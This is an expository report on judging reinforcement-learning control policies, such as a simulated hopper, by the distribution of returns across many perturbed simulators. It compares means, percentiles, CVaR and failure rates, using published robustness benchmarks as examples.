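# Judging control policies by the distribution of returns across many perturbed simulators

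## Policies, perturbed simulators and return distributions

A control policy is a rule that maps what a machine senses to the action it takes next. In robotics the rule is now often a neural network, and engineers commonly train it by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions and receives a numerical reward at every step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. This takes very many attempts, and the early ones go badly, so most of the training happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would move.

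A simulator needs values for the robot's mass, the floor's grip, and the lag between a command and the motor's response. None of these values will exactly match the real machine, and a policy that works well with one set can fail with a slightly different one. Engineers therefore often test a policy on many altered copies of the simulator before running it on hardware, which gives them hundreds or thousands of scores. They usually report the average. This report examines the alternative of reporting the distribution of scores, to show how often the policy fails and how badly.

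### A hopping robot of uncertain mass

A standard test case is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It has four body parts and three joints, and its task is to hop forward as fast as possible. In the version that Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues used for *EPOpt* (2016), a method for training one policy on many simulators, the policy reads twelve numbers at each step (joint positions and velocities) and outputs three torques. The reward for the step is

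$$r = v_x - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2 + 1$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed and $a$ the list of torques. The robot thus earns reward for speed, pays a little for effort, and gets a bonus of 1 for still being upright.

A rollout is one run of the policy from the start of the task to its end. For the hopper, a rollout lasts 1,000 steps unless the torso drops below a set height or tips too far, which ends it early. The return, $G$, is the sum of the rewards over the rollout. A return above about 2,500 means that the hopper kept moving forward for the whole rollout without falling.

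$M(p)$ is the simulator with the list of physical parameters $p$. The nominal simulator has every parameter at its default or best-estimate value, and a perturbed simulator has at least one parameter changed. A perturbation distribution gives how likely each value of $p$ is. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied four parameters of the hopper, drawing each from a truncated normal distribution. Torso mass centres on 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and stays between 3 and 9. Ground friction centres on 2 and stays between 1.5 and 2.5. Joint damping ranges from 1 to 4, and joint inertia from 0.5 to 1.5.

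The policy never learns the value of $p$. It has to cope with a heavy torso or a slippery floor from what it senses.

Testers normally draw a parameter such as torso mass once and hold it for the whole rollout, because it does not change between hops. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues call this the static case in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026). They contrast it with resampled parameters, which take a new random value at every step. The choice affects low returns most, because favorable and unfavorable resampled values partly cancel within a rollout, while an unfavorable static value lasts until the end.

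To test a policy, the engineer freezes it, draws $N$ parameter lists $p_1, \dots, p_N$, and runs it in each of the $N$ simulators. The simulators should be held out, meaning that nobody used them to train the policy or to pick it from among several candidates. Held-out simulators can still closely resemble the training ones, as when both sets come from the same distribution. A harder test goes beyond the training range. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) tests a two-legged walker by multiplying mass, inertia, friction and torque, one family at a time, by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, and counts factors outside 0.8 to 1.2 as out of distribution.

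Many benchmarks use a fixed grid like that one instead of random draws. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of 17 robust learning methods with a shared test suite, multiplies the hopper's gravity, body shape and motor gearing by eight factors each, between 0.6 and 1.4. The points in a grid have no probabilities attached, so failure at a tenth of them can be read as a 10% chance of failure only if there is reason to believe that all the points are equally likely.

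### Three sources of spread

Suppose a laboratory trains the hopper policy five times from scratch, tests each resulting policy in 100 simulators, and runs 20 rollouts in every simulator. The 10,000 returns differ for three reasons. The simulators have different masses and frictions. Rollouts within one simulator differ because the hopper starts from a slightly different posture each time, or because there is noise in the sensors or the policy's actions. The five policies differ because each training run started with different random network weights and used different random experience.

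This section covers how much a fixed policy's returns vary between simulators. That variation is what matters when installing the policy on a machine whose exact mass and friction are unknown.

Once the policy is fixed, two kinds of spread remain, and the law of total variance separates them. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) applies the law to the return:

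$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}_p\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid p]\big) + \mathbb{E}_p\big(\mathrm{Var}[G \mid p]\big)$$

The first term after the equals sign measures how much the average return varies between simulators. The second term is the variance among rollouts inside each simulator, averaged over simulators. The first is usually called epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from not knowing the true parameters, and the second is called aleatoric uncertainty, because it comes from chance.

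A hypothetical example shows why the split is useful. One hopper returns 100 in every rollout in half of the simulators and 0 in every rollout in the other half. Another returns 100 in half of its rollouts and 0 in the rest, in every simulator. Their pooled returns are indistinguishable, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500. But an engineer can look up which simulators the first hopper fails in, perhaps find that they all simulate a heavy torso, and weigh the real robot. Knowing the mass would not help with the second hopper, because it fails by chance in every simulator.

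The number of rollouts per simulator therefore changes what a plot of returns means. With one rollout in each, the plot mixes both kinds of spread. If each point is instead an average over 20 rollouts, the hopper that fails by chance scores about 50 in every simulator, though no single rollout gives that score. Rajeswaran and colleagues define their training goal on each simulator's average return, but their algorithm ranks single rollouts, one from each of 240 simulators, so some of the "worst simulators" it selects may be there only because of an unlucky start. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, deliberately pool the two kinds of spread. They treat unknown parameters, starting conditions and random motion as one source of chance, and each rollout as an independent draw from it. Averaging and pooling are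 both defensible if the paper states which it uses.

The spread between training runs causes more confusion, because papers on robustness routinely draw it in plots with a physical parameter on the horizontal axis. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) tested hopper policies under altered torso mass and friction. They trained from five random seeds, averaged each policy's return over 20 rollouts, and shaded a 95% confidence interval across the five seeds. The shaded band shows the uncertainty about the training method's average result at a given mass, not the range of results a robot might obtain there. In the hopper plots of Rajeswaran and colleagues, a similar-looking band runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the returns themselves, which vary at a given parameter setting because the starting conditions do. In both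 cases, the spread between simulators appears in how the curve changes along the horizontal axis, not in the width of the band.

There is also a plain arithmetical reason why a confidence interval over seeds cannot stand in for the spread of results. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) works out the variance of an average score taken over $R$ training runs with $S$ test rollouts each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{\text{variance between runs}}{R} + \frac{\text{variance between rollouts}}{R\,S}$$

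With enough training runs, both terms shrink towards zero, and so does the error bar, but the share of simulators in which the robot falls does not change. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction and rejects confidence intervals as a measure of variability. It proposes separate measures for variation over time within a training run, across training runs, and across rollouts of a fixed policy, but none for variation across simulators. Chen and colleagues vary the simulator, with five seeds and 20 rollouts per condition, but their headline score averages over simulators, seeds and rollouts (they also break the scores down by the size of the perturbation).

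### Formulas for the distribution and its lower tail

Take one fixed policy and $N$ held-out simulators, with one return from each: $G_1, \dots, G_N$. The empirical cumulative distribution is the share of simulators in which the return was $x$ or less:

$$\hat F(x) = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } G_i \le x}{N}$$

The empirical distribution function, plotted against $x$, is a step function that rises from 0 to 1. It shows every return in the test and omits only which simulator produced each one.

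The quantile at level $\alpha$ is the lowest return at which the staircase has reached height $\alpha$:

$$q_\alpha = \min\{x : \hat F(x) \ge \alpha\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$ this is the 10th percentile. The worst tenth of the results fall below it, but its value does not depend on how far below they fall.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that comes from finance, fills that gap. It is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of the results:

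$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u\,du$$

The integral looks heavier than it is. With 100 simulators and $\alpha = 0.10$, sort the returns and average the ten lowest.

The failure probability is the chance that a rollout in a randomly drawn simulator fails, and the test estimates it by $k/N$, where $k$ is the number of failures. This requires a definition of failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for accepting or rejecting policies from outside vendors, counts a rollout as failed if it misses the goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget. It uses both conditions because a policy that ended every rollout immediately would break no safety limit but would be useless. A failure also may not show up in the return. For example, a hopper that falls at step 990 has already collected nearly all of its reward.

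Control engineers often work with costs, where low is good. Setting the cost to $J = -G$ turns everything round: the bad results now lie in the upper tail, and the level changes as well. Vincent and colleagues write CVaR for costs as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(J) = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 q_u(J)\,du$$

so the worst tenth corresponds to $\tau = 0.90$ for costs and to $\alpha = 0.10$ for returns. The two values are equal apart from the sign. A paper that reports "CVaR at 90%" of a cost and one that reports "CVaR at 10%" of a return are, in all likelihood, measuring the same thing.

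### A toy example with 100 simulators

In this invented example, an engineer tests two policies in the same 100 held-out simulators. Policy A returns 100 in 95 of them and 0 in the other 5. Policy B returns 93 in all 100. A return below 50 counts as a failure.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95 | 93 |
| 10th percentile | 100 | 93 |
| 5th percentile | 0 | 93 |
| CVaR at 10% | 50 | 93 |
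| Failure probability | 5% | 0% |

Policy A has the higher mean, and its lead is wider at the 10th percentile. A's failures make up only 5% of its returns, so its 10th percentile is 100. A single quantile can therefore miss a tail, just as a mean can. CVaR at 10% includes the failures because it averages A's ten lowest returns, of which five are 0 and five are 100, giving 50.

The 10th percentile can miss a change that the mean reflects. Suppose A's five failures wreck the robot and score −1,000 instead of 0. The mean drops from 95 to 45 and CVaR at 10% from 50 to −450, while the 10th percentile is still 100. The 5th percentile does reflect the failures, but only barely. If failures score 0, reducing the number of failing simulators from five to four raises the 5th percentile from 0 to 100, but CVaR at 10% only from 50 to 60.

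CVaR also depends on a chosen level, but the choice matters less in this example. B has the better CVaR at every level up to about 71%. Above that, A's many good results outweigh its five zeros.

The formula for CVaR needs care when many returns are equal, as they are here. Chan and colleagues define it as the average of all returns at or below the quantile. Policy A's 10% quantile is 100 and none of its returns exceed 100, so this definition gives 95, the plain mean. It gives the same result as the integral form when the distribution is continuous. Returns from robots that either finish the task or fall over tend to cluster at a few values, so the safe choice for them is to compute the integral form, or simply the average of the ten worst returns out of a hundred.

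## The case for a single average score

In the toy example, policy A has a higher mean than policy B, 95 against 93, although it fails in five of the 100 simulators. Someone who trusts averages would pick A. Suppose an owner has 1,000 robots whose masses and frictions vary as they do across the test simulators. Under A, about 50 robots fail, but the fleet still collects about 95,000 points, compared with 93,000 under B. If a failed rollout is worth 0 to the owner and a good one is worth 100, choosing B gives up about 2,000 points to avoid failures that the average already counts.

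### Why the expected return might be enough

Reinforcement learning optimizes the same quantity. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define a policy's performance as its expected return and note that the average over test rollouts is an unbiased estimate of it. When training covers many simulators, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\rho}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid p]\,\big]$$

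where $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ the perturbation distribution. A mean over held-out simulators therefore measures what the training tried to maximize.

Suppose the policy fails with probability $f$, and a failure costs $C$ more than a success. Failures then lower the mean by $f \times C$, which is how an insurer would price them. Two things have to be right for this to work. The reward must give each failure its true cost, and $\rho$ must give each simulator its true probability. (A bad choice of $\rho$ can also fill the average with hopeless cases, as in a maze task in *GEM* (2026) where every method scored near zero once the masses changed.)

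An average of utilities can rank policies even for an owner who has only one robot and will experience a single outcome. In utility theory, a person whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms ranks them by expected utility, for some utility function. If losing the only robot would ruin the owner, that loss gets a very large negative utility, so the average takes the owner's caution into account.

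Because every rollout contributes to the mean, it also needs fewer simulators than a tail estimate for the same precision. If returns are normally distributed, estimating CVaR at 10% as precisely as the mean takes nearly four times as many simulators, and CVaR at 1% takes about 21 times as many.

A mean also ranks any two policies, which comparing whole distributions often cannot do. One distribution clearly beats another if, at every score, at least as large a share of its results lies above that score. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that this seldom happens on benchmarks with many tasks, because the curves plotting these shares often cross at several points. The curves for A and B also cross, since A scores above 95 more often and B scores above 50 more often. But CVaR at a fixed level also ranks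 all policies, so crossing curves are a reason to report a single number, though not specifically the mean.

### Averages in recent papers

Averages remain the usual way to report robustness in 2026, although Rajeswaran and colleagues published a table of percentiles ten years earlier. Chen and colleagues rescale each mean return so that, for the hopper, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. They average these scores over the settings of one factor, such as gravity, then over the factors in a task, then over tasks. Each method's bar in their main chart summarizes 11,000 rollouts from 110 perturbed settings. This works well for broad comparisons of methods. For example, it shows that robust training methods lead standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest perturbations but by only 5.1 under the strongest.

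Other papers average over very different disturbances. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) has a results column that combines nine of them, including brief jolts to the robot's actions, randomly dropped commands, and changes in mass and friction. The column averages over episodes, then disturbances, then three training seeds. A policy that scores zero under one disturbance and full marks under the other eight gets 89% of the full score, the same as a policy that loses 11% under each.

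*Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports the mean cost separately for each perturbation setting, over 50 or 100 rollouts per training seed. It tests simulated pendulums under a constant sideways force and, separately, with changed link masses.

Some papers define robustness through the average score. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the percentage drop in mean score when the simulator changes. With mild changes to a running robot's joints, its method's mean score drops from 67.4 to 54.4, or 19.3%, while two rival methods lose more than half of theirs. The difference is large, but a 19.3% drop could mean that every rollout went somewhat worse or that about one in five collapsed.

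In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) compared three controllers for reducing vibration in car powertrains: a conventional one designed from the nominal model, a neural network trained on perturbed simulators, and a combination of the two. They varied masses, damping and the play between gears by up to 50% either way, along with the signal the controller had to follow. They tested 100 random draws and all 256 combinations in which every value sits at one end of its range, and repeated both tests with five training seeds for the two controllers with a learned part.

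| Controller | Mean error, random draws | Mean error, extreme combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Combined | 0.70 | 1.09 |

The conventional controller has the best mean over random draws and the worst over extreme combinations. A defender of averages can reply that extreme combinations deserve almost no weight, because a random draw almost never puts all eight values at their limits. The case for the combined controller then requires that extreme values be more likely in real cars than in the random draws, or that harm grow more than in proportion to the error. Either may well be true. On a physical test bench, the combined controller had the smaller error in both configurations tested (0.234 against 0.263, and 0.361 against 0.369), but two configurations are too few to settle which weighting is right.

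### The interquartile mean

A few extreme scores can distort a mean. Researchers often rescale scores on Atari video games so that 1 is human level. Agarwal and colleagues cite two algorithms that scored above 50 on a single game, which alone adds about 0.9 to a mean over 55 games. The median avoids this but is unstable. On one Atari benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that it takes about 50 to 100 training runs to estimate the median reliably, and most published results on that benchmark came from three or five runs.

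They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all tasks and training runs. It varies less than the median from one set of training runs to the next, and outliers barely affect it. This suits their question of whether one training algorithm would beat another again if somebody repeated the experiment, because a single unlucky run should not decide the answer. Researchers still use it for this purpose. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, reports it beside the ordinary mean because it is less sensitive to outlying seeds.

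The interquartile mean excludes the lowest quarter of the scores, which is where the failures are in a robustness test. Policy A's interquartile mean is 100 and B's is 93, so A's lead grows from two points to seven. A could fail in 25 of the 100 simulators and still have an interquartile mean of 100, although its ordinary mean would drop to 75. Agarwal and colleagues do not propose the interquartile mean as a safety measure, and they advise plotting the full distribution of scores as well.

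The optimality gap, another of their measures, fits a robustness test better. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, so results above the target cannot make up for failures below it. But the ranking can depend on the target. With a target of 93, A has a gap of 4.65 and B has none. With a target of 100, A's gap is 5 and B's is 7, so A is ahead again.

### How the price of a failure decides the ranking

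Herremans and colleagues point out that the value of a terminated state is zero by construction, so a robot that falls in the hopper task loses only the rewards it would still have collected. A fall late in the episode therefore barely lowers the return, even though the owner of a real robot might have to replace a leg after such a fall.

Suppose a benchmark designer adds an explicit penalty $L$, so that a failed rollout scores $-L$. A policy that fails with probability $f$ and otherwise returns $a$ has the mean

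$$(1-f)\,a - f L$$

and it beats a policy that always returns $b$ as long as

$$L < \frac{(1-f)\,a - b}{f}$$

With $a = 100$, $b = 93$ and $f = 0.05$, the ranking of policies A and B flips at a penalty of 40. For a policy that fails in only 1% of simulators, the ranking flips at 600.

| Failure penalty | Mean of A (fails in 5%) | Mean of a policy that fails in 1% | Mean of B (never fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
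| 0 | 95 | 99 | 93 |
| 100 | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 89 | 93 |

Each policy behaves the same way in every row, and only the penalty for failure changes. A designer who sets that penalty to 0 will recommend A, while one who sets it to 100 will recommend B.

The values that published reward functions assign to outcomes can be very wrong. Knox and colleagues examined nine reward functions from papers on autonomous driving and computed the return for a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

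They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving became worse than parking. If parking scores 0, a successful trip $S$ and a crash $-L$, driving breaks even with parking at $L/S$ successful trips per crash. With trips of 10 km, setting the break-even point at one crash per million kilometers requires a crash penalty about 100,000 times the reward for a trip. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would break even at about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. These papers date from 2017 to 2020, one of them concerned a racing game, and several judged their policies by measures other than return. Still, a mean of such returns is almost no evidence of whether a car is fit for the road.

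Two robot tasks in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues help to separate the flaws of a score that leaves something out from the flaws of averaging. In the first, a robot arm opens a drawer in altered simulators. A policy trained by ordinary randomization matched the 99.6% success rate of one trained with safety constraints, but it exceeded the limit on joint strain in every rollout. The constrained policy stayed within the limit in 84% of them. The success score records only whether the drawer opened, so a plot of every score would hide the excess strain as completely as the mean does.

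The second task is a walking humanoid. The two policies with the highest average return over five altered conditions stayed upright in only about a quarter of rollouts when commands reached the motors late. When Chen and colleagues looked at delays alone, the policy that stayed upright most often also had the highest return. The reward did reflect the falls in this task, but averaging the delay results with those from the other conditions hid them.

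### When better prices are possible

The natural reply is to correct the reward, which is easier in testing than in training. A learner that faces a heavy crash penalty from the start may learn to stand still, and Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the policy improves. In a test the policy is already fixed, so the engineer only has to rescore the recorded rollouts with the corrected reward.

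Finding those prices is the hard part. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, and they found more to build on than they expected. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when it weighed small changes in risk. The approach looks workable for a robot arm in a fenced-off warehouse cell, because one company bears nearly all the costs and knows what a repair or an hour of downtime costs, and a simulator can detect a dropped parcel.

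Driving is much harder, because passengers, pedestrians and regulators all have a stake, and fines, lost time and jail terms have no obvious common unit. Even progress towards the destination is hard to value. A car that always stops halfway and a service that cancels half its trips cover the same expected distance, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that no safety standard, including the road-vehicle standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF, defines safety in a form that a reward designer could use.

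Penalizing failures correctly also weakens the argument that a mean needs fewer simulators. Suppose a policy returns 100 except in one simulator per thousand, where it fails and returns −6,900. Its true mean is 93. A test with 100 simulators has about a 90% chance of including no failures, which gives a mean of 100. With one failure, the mean is 30. When failures are rare and heavily penalized, they cause most of the variance in the estimated mean, so estimating the mean well takes about as many simulators as estimating the failure probability.

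Publishing the failure rate beside the mean, as *Taming the Adversary* does for one of its two pendulum tasks, avoids part of the problem of relying on the benchmark's penalty for failure. It lets owners adjust the mean for a different penalty, which they couldn't do from the mean alone. An owner who thinks the penalty should be 100 points larger can multiply 100 by the failure rate and subtract the result from the mean. For policy A, that is 5 points, which lowers its mean from 95 to 90 and puts it behind B.

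## The case for reporting the whole distribution

Owners who are given only a failure rate can decide how heavily to weigh a failure, but they have to accept the tester's definition of failure. One owner may be content with a slow hopper that stays upright, while another needs a fast one. The return distribution gives the share of simulators in which the policy scores below any threshold, so each owner can also choose which scores count as failures. Owners can also calculate the mean, CVaR and every percentile from the distribution, which the mean alone isn't enough to reconstruct.

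In 2016, Rajeswaran and colleagues published both the means and the percentiles of the returns for nine hopper policies, and their table is still a good example of how much the two can differ.

### EPOpt and its table of percentiles

By 2016, researchers had trained policies on varied simulators to maximize average return. Robust control, an older branch of control theory, designed for the worst case instead, usually without assigning probabilities to the possible cases. Rajeswaran and colleagues wanted something in between. Their method, EPOpt, trains a policy to maximize average return over the worst fraction ε of simulators, which makes CVaR the training objective.

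In each round of training, EPOpt runs its policy once in each of 240 simulators and keeps the fraction ε of rollouts with the lowest returns. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy using only those rollouts. Setting ε = 0.1 keeps 24 rollouts and discards 216, while ε = 1 keeps all 240 and reduces the method to ordinary training on random simulators. Learning was unstable if ε was small from the start, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used every rollout for the first 100 rounds and only the worst fraction for the next 100.

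For the hopper, the simulators differed in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained eight policies with values of ε between 0.05 and 1, and a ninth in a single simulator with all four parameters at their central values. They tested all nine on a grid of parameter values. Four of the nine gave these returns:

| Training | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
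|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 | 3,088 | 3,272 |
| ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 | 3,557 | 3,604 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 | 3,336 | 3,396 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 | 2,966 | 3,083 |

A hopper that never falls scores above about 2,500, so a lower return counts as a failure, and the percentiles give a range for each policy's failure rate. The policy with the best mean (ε = 1) has a 25th percentile of 1,928, so it fails in more than a quarter of the test cases. With ε = 0.1, the 5th percentile is below 2,500 and the 10th is above it, so that policy fails in 5% to 10% of cases. The policy trained in one simulator fails in between half and three quarters of them. Choosing ε = 1 over ε = 0.1 raises the mean return by 161 points per rollout, or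 about 5%, but leads to at least two and a half times as many failures.

These failure rates are rough, because a fall late in the rollout can go uncounted. A hopper that collects 3.46 points per step, the median rate for ε = 1, passes 2,500 after about 720 steps. The rates also weight every grid point equally. Torso mass was more than one standard deviation from its central value in about 28% of training draws, but it is that far out at about half the points on an evenly spaced grid. If the failures lie mostly at extreme masses, the grid makes all the policies look worse than random draws would.

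Chance in training probably affected the table too. If training on the worst rollouts protects the lower tail, the 5th percentile should fall steadily as ε rises. It falls from 1,662 at ε = 0.05 to 984 at ε = 0.5, but then rises to 1,198 at ε = 1. The table has no error bars to show how much retraining would change each row. The gap between 1,928 and 3,223 at the 25th percentile is probably too large for chance to explain fully, especially as the next four values of ε above 0.05 all give a 25th percentile above 3,100.

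In the tests so far, the grid covered parameters that had also varied in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues ran a harder test. They fixed torso mass at 6 during training, varied only friction, damping and inertia, and then tested the policy at other masses. It worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than the policy trained on varied masses. This is mildly encouraging, since every perturbation distribution leaves something out, but the test covers only one omitted parameter on one simulated robot.

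EPOpt's later results as a training method are mixed. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) retested it on six simulated tasks, with 1,000 test rollouts each. They counted successes, such as walking 20 meters, rather than comparing rewards, because a heavier robot can earn a different reward for the same walk. Ordinary training on random simulators produced a hopper that succeeded in 40% of rollouts within the training range, and EPOpt nearly doubled that. EPOpt also helped on two more tasks, but it did worse than ordinary training on the remaining three, and it generally failed to learn when they combined it with a different learning algorithm.

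*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor that avoids wasting most of the rollouts by shifting the training distribution towards the harder simulators. Its policies adapt to a new simulator over two episodes. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised CVaR at 5%, measured over 1,000 test tasks, in all 18 experiments on simulated robots, but it raised the mean in only five. A reader who saw only the means would conclude that the method usually doesn't help.

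### What a standard deviation leaves out

Many papers report a standard deviation alongside the mean, and those two numbers fully describe a bell curve. The EPOpt returns are far from a bell curve. With ε = 0.1, their mean is 3,063 and their standard deviation is 579. A bell curve with those values would have a 10th percentile of 2,321 and a 5th percentile of 2,111, but the actual values are 2,848 and 1,618. The policy does well in almost all the simulators and much worse in the rest. Its return falls by only 548 points between the 90th and 10th percentiles, then by 1,230 between the 10th and 5th.

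For the policy trained in one simulator, half the returns are below 1,323 and a quarter are above 3,088. The returns seem to form two clusters, one of falls and one of complete runs, with the mean of 1,710 between them, where returns are sparse. A plot of all the returns would show whether they do. In a step plot of the empirical distribution, each cluster appears as a steep climb and a gap between clusters as a flat stretch. A histogram makes clusters easier to see, but wide bars can merge two clusters and narrow bars can create meaningless gaps.

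A small standard deviation is not always good. The policy with ε = 0.05 has the smallest standard deviation in the table, 502, but it scores lower than the policy with ε = 0.1 at every listed percentile except the 5th, where it scores 44 points higher. Its returns vary less mainly because its good results are worse.

Chan and colleagues recommend measuring spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because outliers barely affect it. They pair it with CVaR because the interquartile range cuts off the tails. For the policy with ε = 0.1, the interquartile range is 113 points, and it would still be 113 if every return below the 10th percentile were zero.

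### Spread over repeated rollouts and over training runs

Two well-known papers also argue for looking beyond the average, but the distributions they plot are not spreads over simulators.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, studied how much a fixed policy's return varies when the same noisy task is repeated. They imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, and a second robot that cooks a decent breakfast every day. The two have the same mean return, though most people would prefer the second. To let users express that preference, Flageat and colleagues propose a score called the lower confidence bound:

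$$\mathrm{LCB} = \text{mean return} - w \times \text{spread}$$

The user chooses the weight $w$, and $w = 0$ gives the mean. Despite its name, the score describes variation between rollouts, not uncertainty about an estimate. The main measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the returns' distances from the median return.

This measure does not work for their own example if all good breakfasts score 100 and all burnt ones score 0. The median return is then 100, and 85% of the distances from it are zero, so the MAD is also zero and the robot is not penalized for burning the eggs at any weight. Likewise, policy A in the toy example keeps its score of 95 and its lead over B at every weight. With the standard deviation in place of the MAD, which Flageat and colleagues also tried, B overtakes A once $w$ exceeds about 0.09.

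Their experiments used 256 rollouts per policy. On a simulated four-legged robot with random starting positions, a standard learning algorithm had a mean return of 7,269 and a MAD of 1.70, while a method that also rewards consistency had a mean return of 5,156 and a MAD of 0.11. The second method scores higher only if the weight on MAD is above roughly 1,300. It's hard to see how a user would choose that weight, but they could read two plotted distributions directly.

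In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a robot against a second network that pushes it off balance. They trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds and plotted the sorted returns as percentile curves. A low point at the left of a curve means that some training runs produced a bad policy, which matters to a team that can train only once. A team that can train 50 policies and keep the best would see little difference on the hopper without disturbances, where the best policy scored 3,590 with their method and 3,614 with ordinary training. They tested altered simulators separately, plotting return against torso mass and friction, and found that policies trained against the second network kept more of their return.

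### Tracing failures to parameter values

A plot of returns alone does not identify the simulators in which a policy failed, so testers should save each return with the parameters that produced it. The simplest way to diagnose failures is then to plot return against one parameter at a time. Rajeswaran and colleagues did this for hopper policies that were each trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, and found that each became unstable at even slightly different masses. A policy trained with EPOpt on a range of masses succeeded at nearly all of them.

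Some failures occur only when two parameters have unfavorable values at once, such as a heavy torso on a slippery floor. To show these, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew heat maps of the average return, with torso mass on one axis and friction on the other. They chose mass and friction because those two affected the hopper most. A second set of maps shows the 10th percentile of the return over different starting positions. For the policy with ε = 0.1, the second map looks almost the same as the first, so the policy's failures depend mostly on the simulator and very little on the starting position.

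With ten parameters there are 45 possible heat maps, and hardly anyone will study them all. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, turns the question round and estimates which parameter values are typical of failed rollouts. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(p \mid \text{failure}) \propto P(\text{failure} \mid p)\,P(p)$$

where $p$ is the list of parameters. If heavy objects appear in 20% of all test scenes but in 80% of the failed ones, weight is a likely culprit. *RoboLab* trains a neural network to estimate this distribution for many parameters together. The comparison is easiest to interpret if the tester drew the parameters independently. If every heavy object in the test was also slippery, no analysis of the results can separate the two.

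*ROBOGATE* (2026) maps the boundary between success and failure across parameters such as friction and mass, concentrating its tests near that boundary. This should give a more precise map for the same number of rollouts. However, the tested simulators no longer follow the original perturbation distribution, so the share of them that fail is not a failure probability unless the tester reweights the results.

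Saved parameters also let readers compare two policies simulator by simulator. Suppose a third policy has the same distribution as policy A, returning 100 in 95 simulators and 0 in five. If A fails with heavy torsos and the third policy fails on slippery floors, someone with a heavy robot and a dry floor should prefer the third policy.

### Cautious policies for a four-legged robot

The EPOpt table does not show that training for the lower tail is always better. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) compared different degrees of caution on a four-legged robot. They trained five kinds of cautious policy by maximizing the average return while keeping CVaR above a floor. For each kind, CVaR covered a different share of the worst results, from 5% to 75%, with smaller shares giving more caution. They trained a sixth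 kind with PPO, a standard algorithm that maximizes the average return alone.

All the policies learned on flat ground with sensor noise and small changes to the joints. Zeng and Dixit then tested ten training runs of each kind, with 1,000 parallel simulations per run, in eight altered environments:

| Change to the simulator | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting error in the measured speed | CVaR at 5% |
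| Joint commands 0.05 seconds late | CVaR at 5% |
| Rough ground, up to 10 cm high | CVaR at 5% |
| A random push every five seconds | CVaR at 5% |
| Floor friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | CVaR at 25% |
| Old sensor readings 60% of the time | CVaR at 25% |
| Joint gain between 10 and 50 | PPO |
| A 20-degree slope | PPO |

The most cautious policy had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR under drifting speed errors and late commands. PPO did better on the slope and under changed joint gain. Zeng and Dixit attribute this to those two environments being the closest to the training conditions, which is not obvious for the joint gain, since it varied only between 22 and 27 in training. The best degree of caution depended on the perturbation, and a single average over all eight environments would have hidden that.

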